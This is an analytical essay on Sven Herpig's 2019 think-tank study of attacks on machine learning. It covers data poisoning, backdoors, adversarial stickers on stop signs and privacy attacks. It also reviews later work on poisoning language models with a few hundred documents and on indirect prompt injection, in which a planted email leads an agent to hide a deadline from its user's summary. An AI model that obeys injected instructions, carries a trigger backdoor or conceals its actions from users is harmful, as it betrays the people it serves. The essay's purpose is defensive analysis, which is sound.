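# Sven Herpig's "Securing Artificial Intelligence" (2019): a think-tank study of attacks on machine learning

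## The study and the debate it entered in 2019

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program learns how to do a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A spam filter, for example, can learn from emails that people have already sorted, and a car's camera system can learn to recognize stop signs from pictures of them. This gives attackers openings that ordinary software does not have. An attacker who can alter the examples can change what the program learns, and one who knows its weak spots can prepare an input that it will misread. Herpig (2019), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, described these openings for readers in government and asked what they meant for national security. The Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung published the 48-page study in October 2019 as the first part of a series. The "attack surface" in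 its subtitle is all the points at which an attacker could interfere with a machine learning system.

### Author, think tank and working group

Before writing the study, Sven Herpig worked with the IT security staff of Germany's Foreign Office and then as deputy head of the cyber security and society unit at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity agency, according to his profile at CASSIS, the University of Bonn's security-studies centre (*Dr. Sven Herpig*). His doctorate was on the strategic implications of cyber operations for the state. He wrote the 2019 study more for policymakers than for engineers, and he uses its technical material to support an argument about what governments should worry about.

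Herpig headed the work on international cybersecurity policy at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a think tank funded by foundations, public funds and businesses. It renamed itself interface in 2024, saying it wanted to grow from a German institution into a European one (interface, 2024). The year before Herpig's study, its *Outline for a German Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues, 2018) advised the federal government while ministries were still drafting the national strategy.

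Herpig had help from the Transatlantic Cyber Forum, a network of security specialists from civil society, universities and companies. The think tank had set up the forum with support from the Robert Bosch Stiftung and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. The forum's working group on machine learning and information security collaborated on the study online and met for a workshop in Berlin. Herpig thanks 24 people by name, among them Johannes Otterbach of OpenAI, Sven Jacob of the BSI, Maximilian Heinemeyer of the security company Darktrace, Frederike Kaltheuner of Privacy International and the security researcher Thomas Dullien. He states that the views are his own and not necessarily theirs. He does not record who contributed what or where members disagreed, so readers cannot infer from the list that these specialists endorsed the study's conclusions.

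Herpig collected attacks that others had published, sorted them by the stage of development at which they occur, and drew conclusions for policy. The study contains no new experiments. Its 166 notes mix computer science conference papers with company blogs, news stories and online tutorials, so some claims are better supported than others. Ten of the notes cite the same 2016 blog post, *Breaking things is easy*, in which the researchers Nicolas Papernot and Ian Goodfellow wrote that machine learning "works, but may easily be broken". Both were leading specialists on such attacks, but the study relies heavily on this one post, which was already three years old. A synthesis of this kind can show that an attack is possible, but it provides much less evidence of how often anyone carries one out outside a laboratory.

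### The vocabulary

Herpig describes machine learning as building statistical models that make predictions from data. The developer first acquires examples, called *training data*, and prepares them, perhaps by labelling each picture "stop sign" or "no stop sign". The developer then chooses a learning method, trains the system, adjusts it, and installs it where it will be used. In a car, the system would then estimate how likely the sign ahead is to be a stop sign. Learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning. In unsupervised learning, the system looks for patterns in unlabelled data.

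Herpig's terms *classifier* and *model* overlap. A classifier is an algorithm that assigns inputs to categories, such as "dog" and "not a dog". His glossary defines a model as the set of weights or parameters that training produces, which are the numbers that store what a system has learned. Herpig tends to write "classifier" while the system is being developed and "model" once it is in use. That made sense in 2019, when most of the published attacks he could cite were on systems that recognise images, faces or malicious software. It fits less well with systems that mainly write text.

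A *pre-trained model* is one that somebody trains and somebody else reuses or adapts. *Online learning* means that a model keeps learning while it is in use, whether or not it is connected to the internet. Herpig's example is a program that guards a company's network and has to learn on the spot what normal traffic looks like, because no two networks are alike. Both practices save effort, but the people who rely on the model have not controlled everything it learned from.

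Herpig uses a standard definition of security from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its three aims, confidentiality, integrity and availability, apply readily to machine learning. A thief who copies patient records out of a training set violates confidentiality. Someone who secretly relabels pictures of stop signs violates integrity, because the model learns something false, and someone who overloads the server until it stops answering violates availability. Herpig also suggests paying special attention to the traceability of software components and the quality of data. This is sensible, because flaws that enter through the data are harder to find than flaws in code. An inspector can read a line of code and see that it is wrong, but a flaw from the data is somewhere among the model's learned numbers, and knowing where the data came from may be the best hope of finding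 it.

Herpig uses the word "attack" without moral judgement. A person who wears specially made glasses to defeat a repressive government's face recognition is an attacker in his sense, even though that person may well be in the right.

### What the study covers and what it leaves out

Herpig describes three connections between machine learning and security. Defenders can use machine learning to protect computers, attackers can use it to break into them, and systems that rely on machine learning need protection too.

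For defence, Herpig mentions spam filters, malware scanners and programs that cut a network off from the outside when something looks wrong. He also cites Mayhem, a program that won a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and then competed against human hackers at the DEF CON conference. It had to break into devices and find and patch the holes in its own system. For attack, Herpig relies on Dullien, who in 2017 reviewed how an intruder might use machine learning, including to find bugs, deceive users and crack passwords. Dullien concluded that machine learning needs a stable distribution, meaning that the data a system processes in use must resemble the data it learned from.

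Herpig chose to write about protecting machine-learning systems themselves, partly because the other two uses depend on it. A malware scanner can't protect anyone from an intruder who can fool it. He also wanted governments to act before machine learning had spread too widely to be secured afterwards. The builders of the internet and of the "internet of things", the household and industrial devices connected to it, left security for later, and everyone else has been paying for repairs since.

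Herpig leaves out deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, and the use of machine learning to spread disinformation, because he says neither belongs strictly to information security. The boundary is less clear than he suggests. Five months earlier, the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, had pointed out in their *Second Edition of the Franco-German Common Situational Picture* (2019) that criminals could use faked video to pass video identity checks, which is a break-in by most definitions. Still, a study of how machine-learning systems fail can leave out such attacks, because they usually target a person or an identity check.

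The other exclusion is more significant. Herpig assumes that the general hardware and software used to train and run a model, such as chips and operating systems, is not already compromised, for example by a hidden backdoor. The study still covers ordinary break-ins and tampering with programming libraries and other supplies specific to machine learning, which he returned to in the 2020 sequel. He repeats the assumption in a note to a passage about how the global supply chain for hardware and software widens the attack surface, so he clearly did not believe it. The assumption keeps the study to a manageable size, but it means that an agency that buys its computers from abroad faces at least the attacks the study describes, and possibly more.

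### How much interest there was by October 2019

Herpig justified the study partly by pointing to political neglect of the subject. He wrote that researchers had been trading attacks and defences for years, but that on the political level the subject "does not appear to have sparked much interest yet". He made an exception for the executive branches of some governments, which the subject had reached, and gave the Franco-German report as his example. Several documents from 2018 make it possible to check his claim.

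Germany had a limited national position on securing AI systems. One of the fourteen goals in the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) is a high level of IT security for AI systems, to protect them "from manipulation and misuse". The government had put the same goal in its key points for the strategy in July 2018. However, none of the measures in the strategy's opening summary deals with attacks on AI systems. They include at least 100 new professorships, a network of research centres and AI trainers for smaller companies, with about €3 billion in federal money up to 2025. Further on, the government does call for secure and reliable systems in critical infrastructure and for German control over critical hardware and software components, which is as much about dependence on foreign suppliers as about attackers.

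*Machine politics*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) in July 2019, identified a wider gap. It found that the German strategy "almost completely neglects" the military and security side of AI, while the French one includes it. ECFR meant defence and geopolitics in general, not the protection of models from tampering, but the finding still supports Herpig on national security, the field that concerned him most.

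An expert group set up by the European Commission issued ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in April 2019. ANSSI and BSI noted that the group's seven requirements include technical robustness and safety. Herpig's notes do not cite the guidelines, which is a little surprising because the study lists robustness among the fields that need further work.

The closest German precedent, *Künstliche Intelligenz und IT-Sicherheit* (Müller-Quade, 2019), came out the same month. Müller-Quade and seven co-authors wrote it for Plattform Lernende Systeme, an expert platform that the federal research ministry had started in 2017. The white paper already makes Herpig's division between AI that helps defenders, AI used by attackers, and the security of AI systems. It also sorts attacks on learning systems into three types. Attackers can manipulate the input to a finished system, for example by putting stickers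 on a stop sign so that a car no longer recognises it. They can interfere with learning, for instance by planting a backdoor that makes a vehicle steer wrongly in certain situations. Or they can extract private data, as researchers did when they inferred patients' genetic traits from a system for dosing medicine. Herpig cites the white paper three times, once as evidence that the problem had been assessed "on scale" only recently.

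So Herpig did not invent the division, and a ministry-backed group had told German policymakers about these attacks half a year before he did. But the group's publication has only three pages on protecting AI systems, compared with eight on the use of AI in defence. Its proposals for politicians and authorities are mostly about training specialists and helping small and medium-sized companies, although one is for authorities to make sure that nobody can trick a public-service chatbot into giving up personal data. The publicity from acatech, the German academy of engineering, had the same emphasis. *The race in IT security* (2019) began with AI as a tool for defenders and criminals, and covered manipulated AI systems near the end.

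ANSSI and BSI explained the mechanics in more detail in May. They showed how a layer of noise invisible to people makes an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, an error that hardly matters in a searchable picture library but does in border control, medical analysis or a self-driving car. They also explained why pre-trained models are a security problem. Most developers have less data than Google or Facebook, so they build on models that others have trained and shared openly, and anyone involved in training or sharing those models may have tampered with them. The agencies wanted effective defences and evaluation methods for critical uses, but did not say who should be obliged to adopt them.

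Herpig relies heavily on this report, citing it in nine of his notes, but he applies one quotation too broadly. He quotes the agencies' remark about "an extension of the global attack surface" as though it applied to conventional attacks on machine-learning systems in general. In the report, the remark follows a passage on voice assistants, which an attacker can command with ultrasound that the owner cannot hear. The agencies meant that speech had become a new way to control other devices. Herpig's broader claim may be right, but the quotation does not support it.

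The American debate was ahead on policy. Two months before Herpig's study appeared, Comiter (2019) distinguished input attacks on finished systems from poisoning attacks on the process that creates them, in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. Comiter, a doctoral student in computer science, traced both to limitations in the learning methods, which nobody could yet fix like an ordinary bug. He proposed "AI Security Compliance" programmes, modelled on the rules that card-payment businesses follow. Regulators would make them mandatory for government uses, for companies selling AI to government, and for private uses where an attack would severely harm society. They would be optional for lower-risk uses. Herpig made no proposal as definite in 2019, and he does not cite the paper. He does cite a US Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security,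 including on the protection of classified training data, which suggests that at least one legislature was already getting advice on the subject.

In October 2019, the month the study was published, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) announced a specification group on securing AI. The German standards institute DIN followed later that month with a working group on the IT security of AI. Both dates come from *No Safety Without Cybersecure AI*, a 2020 article by EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded project in which Herpig took part. The article nevertheless repeats that the matter is "not part of the policy discourse yet".

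Herpig's claim about political interest was too strong in 2020 and somewhat too strong in 2019. A federal strategy, a Commission expert group and two national agencies had all touched on attacks on machine learning within a year. He had a better case if political interest means duties and money rather than attention, because none of these documents obliged a developer or an authority to do anything about such attacks. The people involved also formed a small circle, at least in Germany. The BSI co-wrote the Franco-German report, one of its staff co-wrote the white paper, another was in Herpig's working group, and Herpig himself had once worked there.

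The study was early but not the first, and its contribution is how it organizes attacks. Comiter and Müller-Quade both sorted them by what they do to the learning system. Herpig followed a model from the collection of its data to the action it finally triggers, across the developer's computers, the operator's computers and the world outside both, and he included ordinary hacking in the same scheme. His example is a program that watches a network and texts the security staff when it detects something odd. If an intruder disables the machine that sends the texts, the staff get no warning, even though the model still works perfectly and no data has been poisoned or input disguised. That attack fits none of Comiter's two types or Müller-Quade's three, and an official responsible for the whole system would need to know about it.

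## The map of attacks, from training data to output

Herpig's map divides machine learning into three areas according to who controls them. The developer controls the *training environment*, which holds the computers, data and tools that produce a model, including any rented cloud servers. The operator who runs the finished model controls the *deployment environment*. The *outside world* is everything that neither of them directly controls, from data brokers to traffic signs. Three stages cross a boundary between areas: data acquisition, learning during use, and output, which may act on physical things such as brakes. *Attack Surface of Machine Learning*, a short summary of the chapter, calls the map generic. It covers all machine-learning models, but not every stage applies to every model.

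### The training environment

The training environment consists of ordinary computers and networks, and an attacker can get in by ordinary means. It is a special target because it holds the training data and the classifier. A change to either carries over into every copy of the finished model, and perhaps into models that other people later build from it.

*Data poisoning* means changing, adding or deleting training examples so that the model learns what the attacker wants. It can begin at the data acquisition stage, before the developer has the data, if the data come from a broker or an open platform such as GitHub. The developer then has to trust everyone who handled the data.

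Herpig gives the example of a face recognition system trained on a set of criminals' pictures. If an attacker deletes everyone with blue eyes from the set, the model "would simply conclude that blue eyed people are in fact innocent". That could happen if the model is trained to sort faces into "criminal" and "not a criminal". Blue-eyed people would then appear only among the non-criminals, and the model may well use eye colour to separate the two groups. But Herpig's example includes only pictures of criminals, so there is no second group to contrast them with.

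Face recognition for finding wanted people usually compares a face at the camera with stored pictures of particular people and estimates whether two pictures show the same person. Deleting the stored pictures of blue-eyed suspects would let those suspects through, but it would not teach the system to ignore blue-eyed people in general. If the police added a new blue-eyed suspect, the system could still find him. An attacker could also remove blue-eyed faces from the much larger collection the developer used to train the system to compare faces. That might make the system less accurate for blue-eyed people, which is very different from treating them as innocent.

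Herpig uses the example again for an attacker who changes nothing but notices that the data contain no blue-eyed people. An attacker who reads the data can learn a model's weak spots in advance. *Data extraction*, the unauthorised copying of data, is also harmful in itself. In February 2019 a security researcher found an unprotected database of SenseNets, a Chinese company that supplied face recognition to the police, with the personal details and movements of about 2.5 million people. The owner of copied data may never find out, because copying does not change the original.

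The developer can decide how to protect data once they are in storage, but Herpig points out that this does not make them secure. By this stage the data have been sorted, labelled and checked for quality, so an intruder's changes may escape inspection. *Model poisoning* targets federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and send only parameter updates to a central server. A malicious participant can attack the model without tampering with any data by sending a doctored update. The server has little to check the update against because, for privacy reasons, it has no access to anyone's data.

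An attacker who reaches the classifier can steal it, damage it or plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. Poisoned data can also create a backdoor. A model with a well-made backdoor works normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests are likely to miss it. Herpig's glossary describes poisoning as raising a model's prediction error, which doesn't fit this case. Developers also struggle to explain individual outputs, so they can't easily tell sabotage from an accidental error. If they retrain the model on the same poisoned data, they recreate the problem.

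Just observing the classifier helps an attacker, because knowing more about it makes most later attacks easier. Herpig distinguishes *black-box* knowledge of only a model's inputs and outputs, partial or *grey-box* knowledge, and *white-box* knowledge of all its inner workings.

### How much poison it takes

Herpig does not estimate how much training data an attacker would have to control to poison a model. Earlier research on language models had assumed a fixed percentage. The largest models would then be the hardest to poison, since even 0.1% of their training text is an enormous amount.

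Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The documents were designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models.

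The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later, shorter training that adapts a model to a task. They taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

This makes data acquisition a more serious weak point than it looked in 2019, because one person could write 250 documents and put them on the web. But the experiments did not demonstrate a complete attack on a commercial product. Producing gibberish is much less harmful than leaking secrets, and a backdoor for more complex behaviour might need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive later safety training, and in one of their experiments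 further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also placed the documents in the training set themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

### The deployment environment

The operator of a model inherits any problems from its training, and may know nothing about how the developer trained it. The operator's own systems add more points of attack.

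An attacker can mislead a model that keeps learning while in use by supplying it with misleading examples. Herpig treats this as another form of data poisoning. The attack is hard to notice because such a model is supposed to adapt, and each example can change it so little that the change looks normal.

At the input stage, the attacker changes the model's input rather than the model itself. An *adversarial example* is an input altered, often slightly, so that a trained model misinterprets it. Herpig separates *spoofing*, where the model mistakes the input for something else, from *evasion*, where it fails to recognise the input. His examples include specially made glasses, reworded spam and voice commands hidden in sound. People may notice nothing odd. White-box knowledge helps, but attackers don't need it, because an example that fools one model often fools another. They can prepare the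 example on their own model and then try it on the target.

Attackers can also target the finished model. They can often buy the product and probe it at leisure, as researchers did with the antivirus program Cylance PROTECT, and the company doesn't see them do it. Intruders in the operator's network can tamper with the model or stop it from running.

At the output stage, an intruder can change a decision before it reaches the people or machines that should act on it, for instance by suppressing an alarm. Attackers can also use a model's output to learn about its training data without breaking into anything. In *model inversion*, they use the model's answers to reconstruct data it learned from, and researchers have recovered recognisable faces from face recognition systems this way. In *membership inference*, they only find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model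 was trained only on patients of an HIV clinic, knowing that somebody's record was included reveals the diagnosis. Herpig writes that inversion needs white-box knowledge or a large number of queries, whereas membership inference can work with black-box access. In both cases the queries may look like ordinary use.

### The outside world

The inputs and many of the models come from the outside world. Herpig expects the attacks that take fewer resources to happen there, because the attacker needs no access to a protected system and the defender cannot install safeguards on somebody else's property. ANSSI and BSI had warned about shared pre-trained models, which attackers can use in this way. If a model with an added backdoor still does its job, the next user has little reason to suspect it.

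Herpig also counts the cloud services of companies such as Google and Microsoft as pre-trained models. The customer sends data through a programming interface, or API, and receives an answer but never holds the model. These services fit awkwardly because he defines the deployment environment by the defender's legitimate control over a model's inner workings, and here the provider has that control while the customer bears many of the consequences. The model is in a deployment environment for the provider but in the outside world for the customer, whose own environment contains only the software that sends the data and acts on the answers. I think the sensible solution is to draw the map twice, once for the provider and once for the customer.

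Souly and colleagues also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo by submitting fine-tuning examples through OpenAI's public interface. A customer who does this takes part in training without controlling the training environment, a case Herpig's definitions don't cover. Herpig was right that an interface moves security work to the provider without removing the danger. His example is an attack that times a model's answers to infer how many layers it has, which helps the attacker build a copy.

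### The car that recognises stop signs

In the first of Herpig's two scenarios, company A photographs traffic signs or buys pictures from a vendor, labels them, trains a model and installs it in a car. The camera sends images to the model, which signals the brakes when it recognises a stop sign. A sensor sends the car's speed back to the model so that it can adjust the braking.

An attacker can interfere with any of these. Tampering with the pictures or the classifier could affect every car that uses the model, but it requires access to company A or its vendor. Altering a road sign requires only stickers and affects only the cars that pass it. Tampering with the speed sensor or the brakes affects a single car, and can do so even when the model reads the sign correctly.

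The best-known evidence for the sticker attack is an experiment that Herpig cites but does not describe. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used a computer to search for one pattern that would mislead a classifier from many distances and angles, and confined it to patches that looked like graffiti or abstract art. They had built both of the classifiers they attacked, so they had white-box knowledge. With the art stickers on a real stop sign, one classifier labeled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a phone on an approaching car. The other labeled it a speed limit of 80 in 80% of the laboratory conditions, and the attack succeeded in 87.5% of the frames from the road.

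These numbers come from tests that favored the attack. Eykholt and colleagues cropped each picture by hand to show the sign, and with less careful cropping the success rates were 70% and 60%. They drove at no more than 20 mph and did not test any car's own recognition system, which must first find the sign in a whole street scene. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* extended the attack to programs that find objects in a scene, using posters and stickers that made a stop sign "disappear".

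Cars on the market were harder to fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the NDSS security conference of February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They rebuilt three published attacks, including the 2017 one, and prepared the stickers using publicly available models because they could not see inside the cars' software. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs in 30 combinations of attack, model, sign and car, with three runs of each. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, which both involved the stop sign and the same car. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks on unfamiliar models.

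Wang and colleagues suspect that one reason is memory. Three of the four cars, after detecting a sign for one second, still had it in memory a minute later and cleared it only after passing the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work throughout the approach, because one correct detection is enough for the car to store the sign. A fake sign, by contrast, only has to be detected once. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that showed no such memory resisted every attack, and the car that was fooled by two of them did have it.

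The tests took place at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park, so they provide little evidence about bad weather or normal speeds. They do show that testing a model outside its product can be misleading. Herpig had allowed for this, writing that such systems usually have redundant safety features that make complete failure unlikely. But the low average does not reduce the risk for the owner of the car that failed.

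### The network monitor

In the second scenario, company B develops the network monitor that texts the security staff, and company C installs it. At C it learns, for example, that 80% of the computers are on before nine on weekdays. If every computer starts up at four on a Saturday morning and sends masses of data to the internet, it raises the alarm.

An attacker can study the classifier at company B for weak spots or disable the machine that sends the texts. In a more interesting attack, the attacker poisons the learning itself by switching on a few computers early one Saturday, then a few more each week, until the program treats the pattern as normal and the real theft no longer stands out. This takes patience and assumes that the attacker already controls computers in the network, so the poisoning hides an intrusion that has partly succeeded.

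Herpig says no outside vendors would be involved in company B's training environment, because the program learns only after installation. That is true of training data, but company B would almost certainly use programming libraries written by others, and he lists malicious libraries as a danger elsewhere in the chapter.

### Language models and agents

Herpig wrote three years before ChatGPT, and the largest gap in his map concerns systems that read and write text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats these systems separately. According to an OECD summary, it lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks for AI that makes predictions, and Herpig covers all three. For AI that generates content, it adds supply-chain attacks, which he also covers, and *prompt injection*, misuse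 and the security of agents, which he mostly leaves out. Agents are models that can act, for instance by sending emails or running programs.

In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that a model reads, and the model follows them. The injection is direct if the attacker types the instructions to the model, and indirect if they are in an email, web page or code file that someone else's agent will open. On Herpig's map, this text would be an input from the outside world. But his input attacks make a model misread something, while a model that follows an injected instruction may have read the text correctly and wrongly treated a stranger's words as an order from its user. The closest example in the study is a hidden voice command that makes a phone's assistant give away data.

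In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues measured the problem with a public competition. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 made-up situations. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one situation, a marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

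Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often they happen. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker would rarely have. Most of the models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. But a 0.5% success rate means one success in 200 attempts, and sending 200 emails costs almost nothing. The requirement to hide the attack also changes Herpig's output stage. In his example an intruder has to suppress the alarm, whereas here the agent itself gives the user a reassuring report.

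Some agents also keep notes from one session to the next. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists poisoned memory as one of four ways research teams broke agents within ten days that July. This resembles the slow corruption of the network monitor, since false information stored one day affects what the system does later. But the notes can be ordinary text outside the model, so the attack may leave the model's parameters unchanged. It therefore doesn't quite fit under either online learning or input processing.

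Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to use against agents. Training agents on known attacks is an obvious defence, but more examples do not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, described a case in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

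## The argument to governments, premise by premise

Herpig draws four findings from his map of attacks. The attack surface is vast and partly uncontrollable. Attackers can pursue various goals and may cause chain reactions. Threat modelling, or setting out who might attack a system and what they could do, is a key requirement for security. Policymakers should look at all the connections between machine learning and security together.

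Herpig doesn't present his findings as steps in an argument, but together with his chapter on national security they form one. Machine learning gives attackers more ways in, and defenders can't guard all of them. Attacks are hard to notice and trace, and the damage is hard to repair. A failure in one automated system can spread to others that depend on it. Developers have mostly built models as if nobody would attack them, while armies and police forces have to expect the most capable attackers. Governments should therefore model threats separately for each field of use, begin with national security, and write security into their AI strategies.

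Herpig lists five goals an attacker may have. Attackers can *steal* information, such as training data or the design of a model. They can *degrade* a system so that it works less well and people stop trusting it, or *disrupt* it so that it stops working. They can *manipulate* it to get a result they want. Or they can *compromise* it to get at something else, for example by tricking a phone's digital assistant to reach the owner's email. One technique can serve several goals, since poisoned data can make a model worse in general or wrong in one chosen case. The list still helps officials, who can ask what someone would gain from attacking a particular system without knowing how the attack would work.

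### More ways in, some of them out of reach

An attacker's options depend on what they know about the model, which data flows they can observe and which parts they can alter. Herpig adds that much of the input comes from sources the defender doesn't control. Attackers can also use all the ordinary ways of breaking into a computer.

ANSSI and BSI were writing about inaudible voice commands when they said that "these are not vulnerabilities of AI systems per se", so the statement is a weaker objection to Herpig's argument than it looks. In the same chapter, they call AI systems vulnerable to adversarial examples and warn of "qualitatively new and AI-specific attack vectors". Herpig responds to the statement by insisting that old and new weaknesses both count. A better objection appears in one of the chapter's footnotes, which says that adversarial examples seem harder to design for network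 traffic and logs than for images. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a BSI paper on neural networks, likewise names computer vision as the field where threats to integrity matter most. The new part of the attack surface may therefore be much larger for a car than for a network monitor.

Extra components can also make an attack harder. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that a spammer must get past. The first layers block attacks at scale, every layer mixes machine learning with other methods, and few events reach the deep learning at the bottom. Herpig is right that machine learning adds openings, but the number of openings is a poor measure of risk when an attacker must get past several layers in a row.

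Defenders can also limit the damage from things they don't control. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, suggest attaching a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label, so that any later change can be detected. This wouldn't stop someone who altered a picture before it was labelled or who got a job as a labeller, but it would leave attackers with fewer and harder options.

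### Detection, attribution and repair

Herpig's first finding also covers the difficulties of responding to an attack, which support a separate step in the argument. The defender has to tell sabotage from accident and then find the culprit. Finding the culprit is harder than after an ordinary break-in because an attacker could have interfered at many stages. In Herpig's example, it might be impossible to prove who put patches on a street to misdirect self-driving cars. Repair can also be slow, because a model may have no direct update channel or its operator may have to wait for another company to fix it.

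Apruzzese and colleagues question how often attackers use the sophisticated methods that researchers study. The gradients in their title measure how small changes to an input would change a model's output, and many laboratory attacks rely on them. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no evidence of a real incident caused by an adversarial example. Herpig could correctly reply that undetected attacks don't get into databases, but that would be true however rare the attacks were. The question therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on reported incidents.

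The researchers obtained data from a security company that runs a deep-learning detector for phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and a small subset of the rest used tricks known for decades. This is stronger evidence than the database search, but the data included only these uncertain cases, so any page that fooled the detector completely would be missing. The researchers' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

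Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winners were the last. Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack by counting queries, which leaves out this human work. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a real attacker takes the cheapest route and that threat models should include its cost.

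*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the critique to systems that detect network intrusions. Real attackers can't see the gradients of such a system, and its operators don't let outsiders query it. That is a good reason not to spend much on protecting network monitors from gradient attacks, but it doesn't apply to the slow poisoning in Herpig's network example, which doesn't need gradients.

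Herpig's call to treat old and new weaknesses together partly answers the critics. He points out that technical researchers concentrate on new attacks while older problems, such as insecure supply chains, remain unsolved. An official who took this seriously would often fix the ordinary weaknesses first, as Apruzzese and colleagues would advise. But the study gives no estimates of cost or likelihood to help the official decide when to move on to the new ones.

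### Chain reactions

If several models rely on each other's decisions, one compromised model can lead the others to wrong decisions too. Herpig expects this danger to grow as networks become larger and more automated, and as machine learning makes decisions faster. In the chapter on national security, he describes rapid cascading effects as among the last things anyone would want in their own military or police systems. Yet he gives no recorded case. His notes include a newspaper story about the sensors on Air France flight 447, but that was an accident, and he cites it for a point about tampering with cars. In a 2020 article for EU Cyber Direct, he repeats the warning about "domino effects" with another hypothetical example, image recognition that identifies enemy vehicles for automated weapons.

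Connections between systems can stop an error from spreading as well as spread it. Facebook's spam detection combines the results of several layers and doesn't respond instantly, so fooling one model doesn't determine the outcome. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, note that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are part of larger pipelines. This supports Herpig's claim that the systems are connected, but whether the next system catches an error or acts on it depends on the design.

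Raff and colleagues describe a case in which one system's error carried over to the next. A Chinese government office used face recognition to validate invoices. Fraudsters stole photographs of other people, used deepfakes to pass the check, and invoiced the government for $77 million under the stolen identities. The payment process relied on the identity check, so fooling the check was enough to defeat both. This was a short chain of failures, nothing like the rapid collapse Herpig has in mind. Raff and colleagues would have prevented the fraud mostly without machine learning, by registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys.

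AI agents make short chains easier to produce, because a hijacked agent can do damage and hide it from its user. The attacks Dziemian and colleagues collected make Herpig's reasoning more plausible than it was in 2019, but they don't demonstrate a cascade across separate systems.

### No opponent, or the strongest ones

Herpig relies on Papernot and Goodfellow's judgement from 2016 for the claim that developers assumed no opponent. Better evidence came four months after his study, in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations for Microsoft. They report in the introduction that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, but in the detailed findings they put the figure at 22 out of 25, because three government organisations did not answer the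 question satisfactorily.

The survey gives very little evidence about government users, who worried Herpig most, because only four of the 28 organisations were governmental. Ten were cybersecurity firms, none were startups, and most operated in the United States or Europe. Among the organisations surveyed, neglect was widespread. Only five said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts believed that popular programming libraries were already secure against such attacks, and one customer of a machine learning service expected the provider to handle the problem.

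Later surveys support the same conclusion. According to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), a study with 72 participants found low awareness of security and privacy threats because practitioners put functionality first. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) cites 15 interviews that found evidence of rudimentary real-world attacks on AI. So there were some attackers, though apparently not very sophisticated ones.

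Companies that neglect defences against attacks on machine learning may be making a sensible choice. One analyst told the Microsoft team that their own organisation's main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Apruzzese and colleagues think practitioners have given defences low priority because real attackers use simple tactics. A survey of missing tools can't show whether companies were careless or sensible, because the tools would be missing either way.

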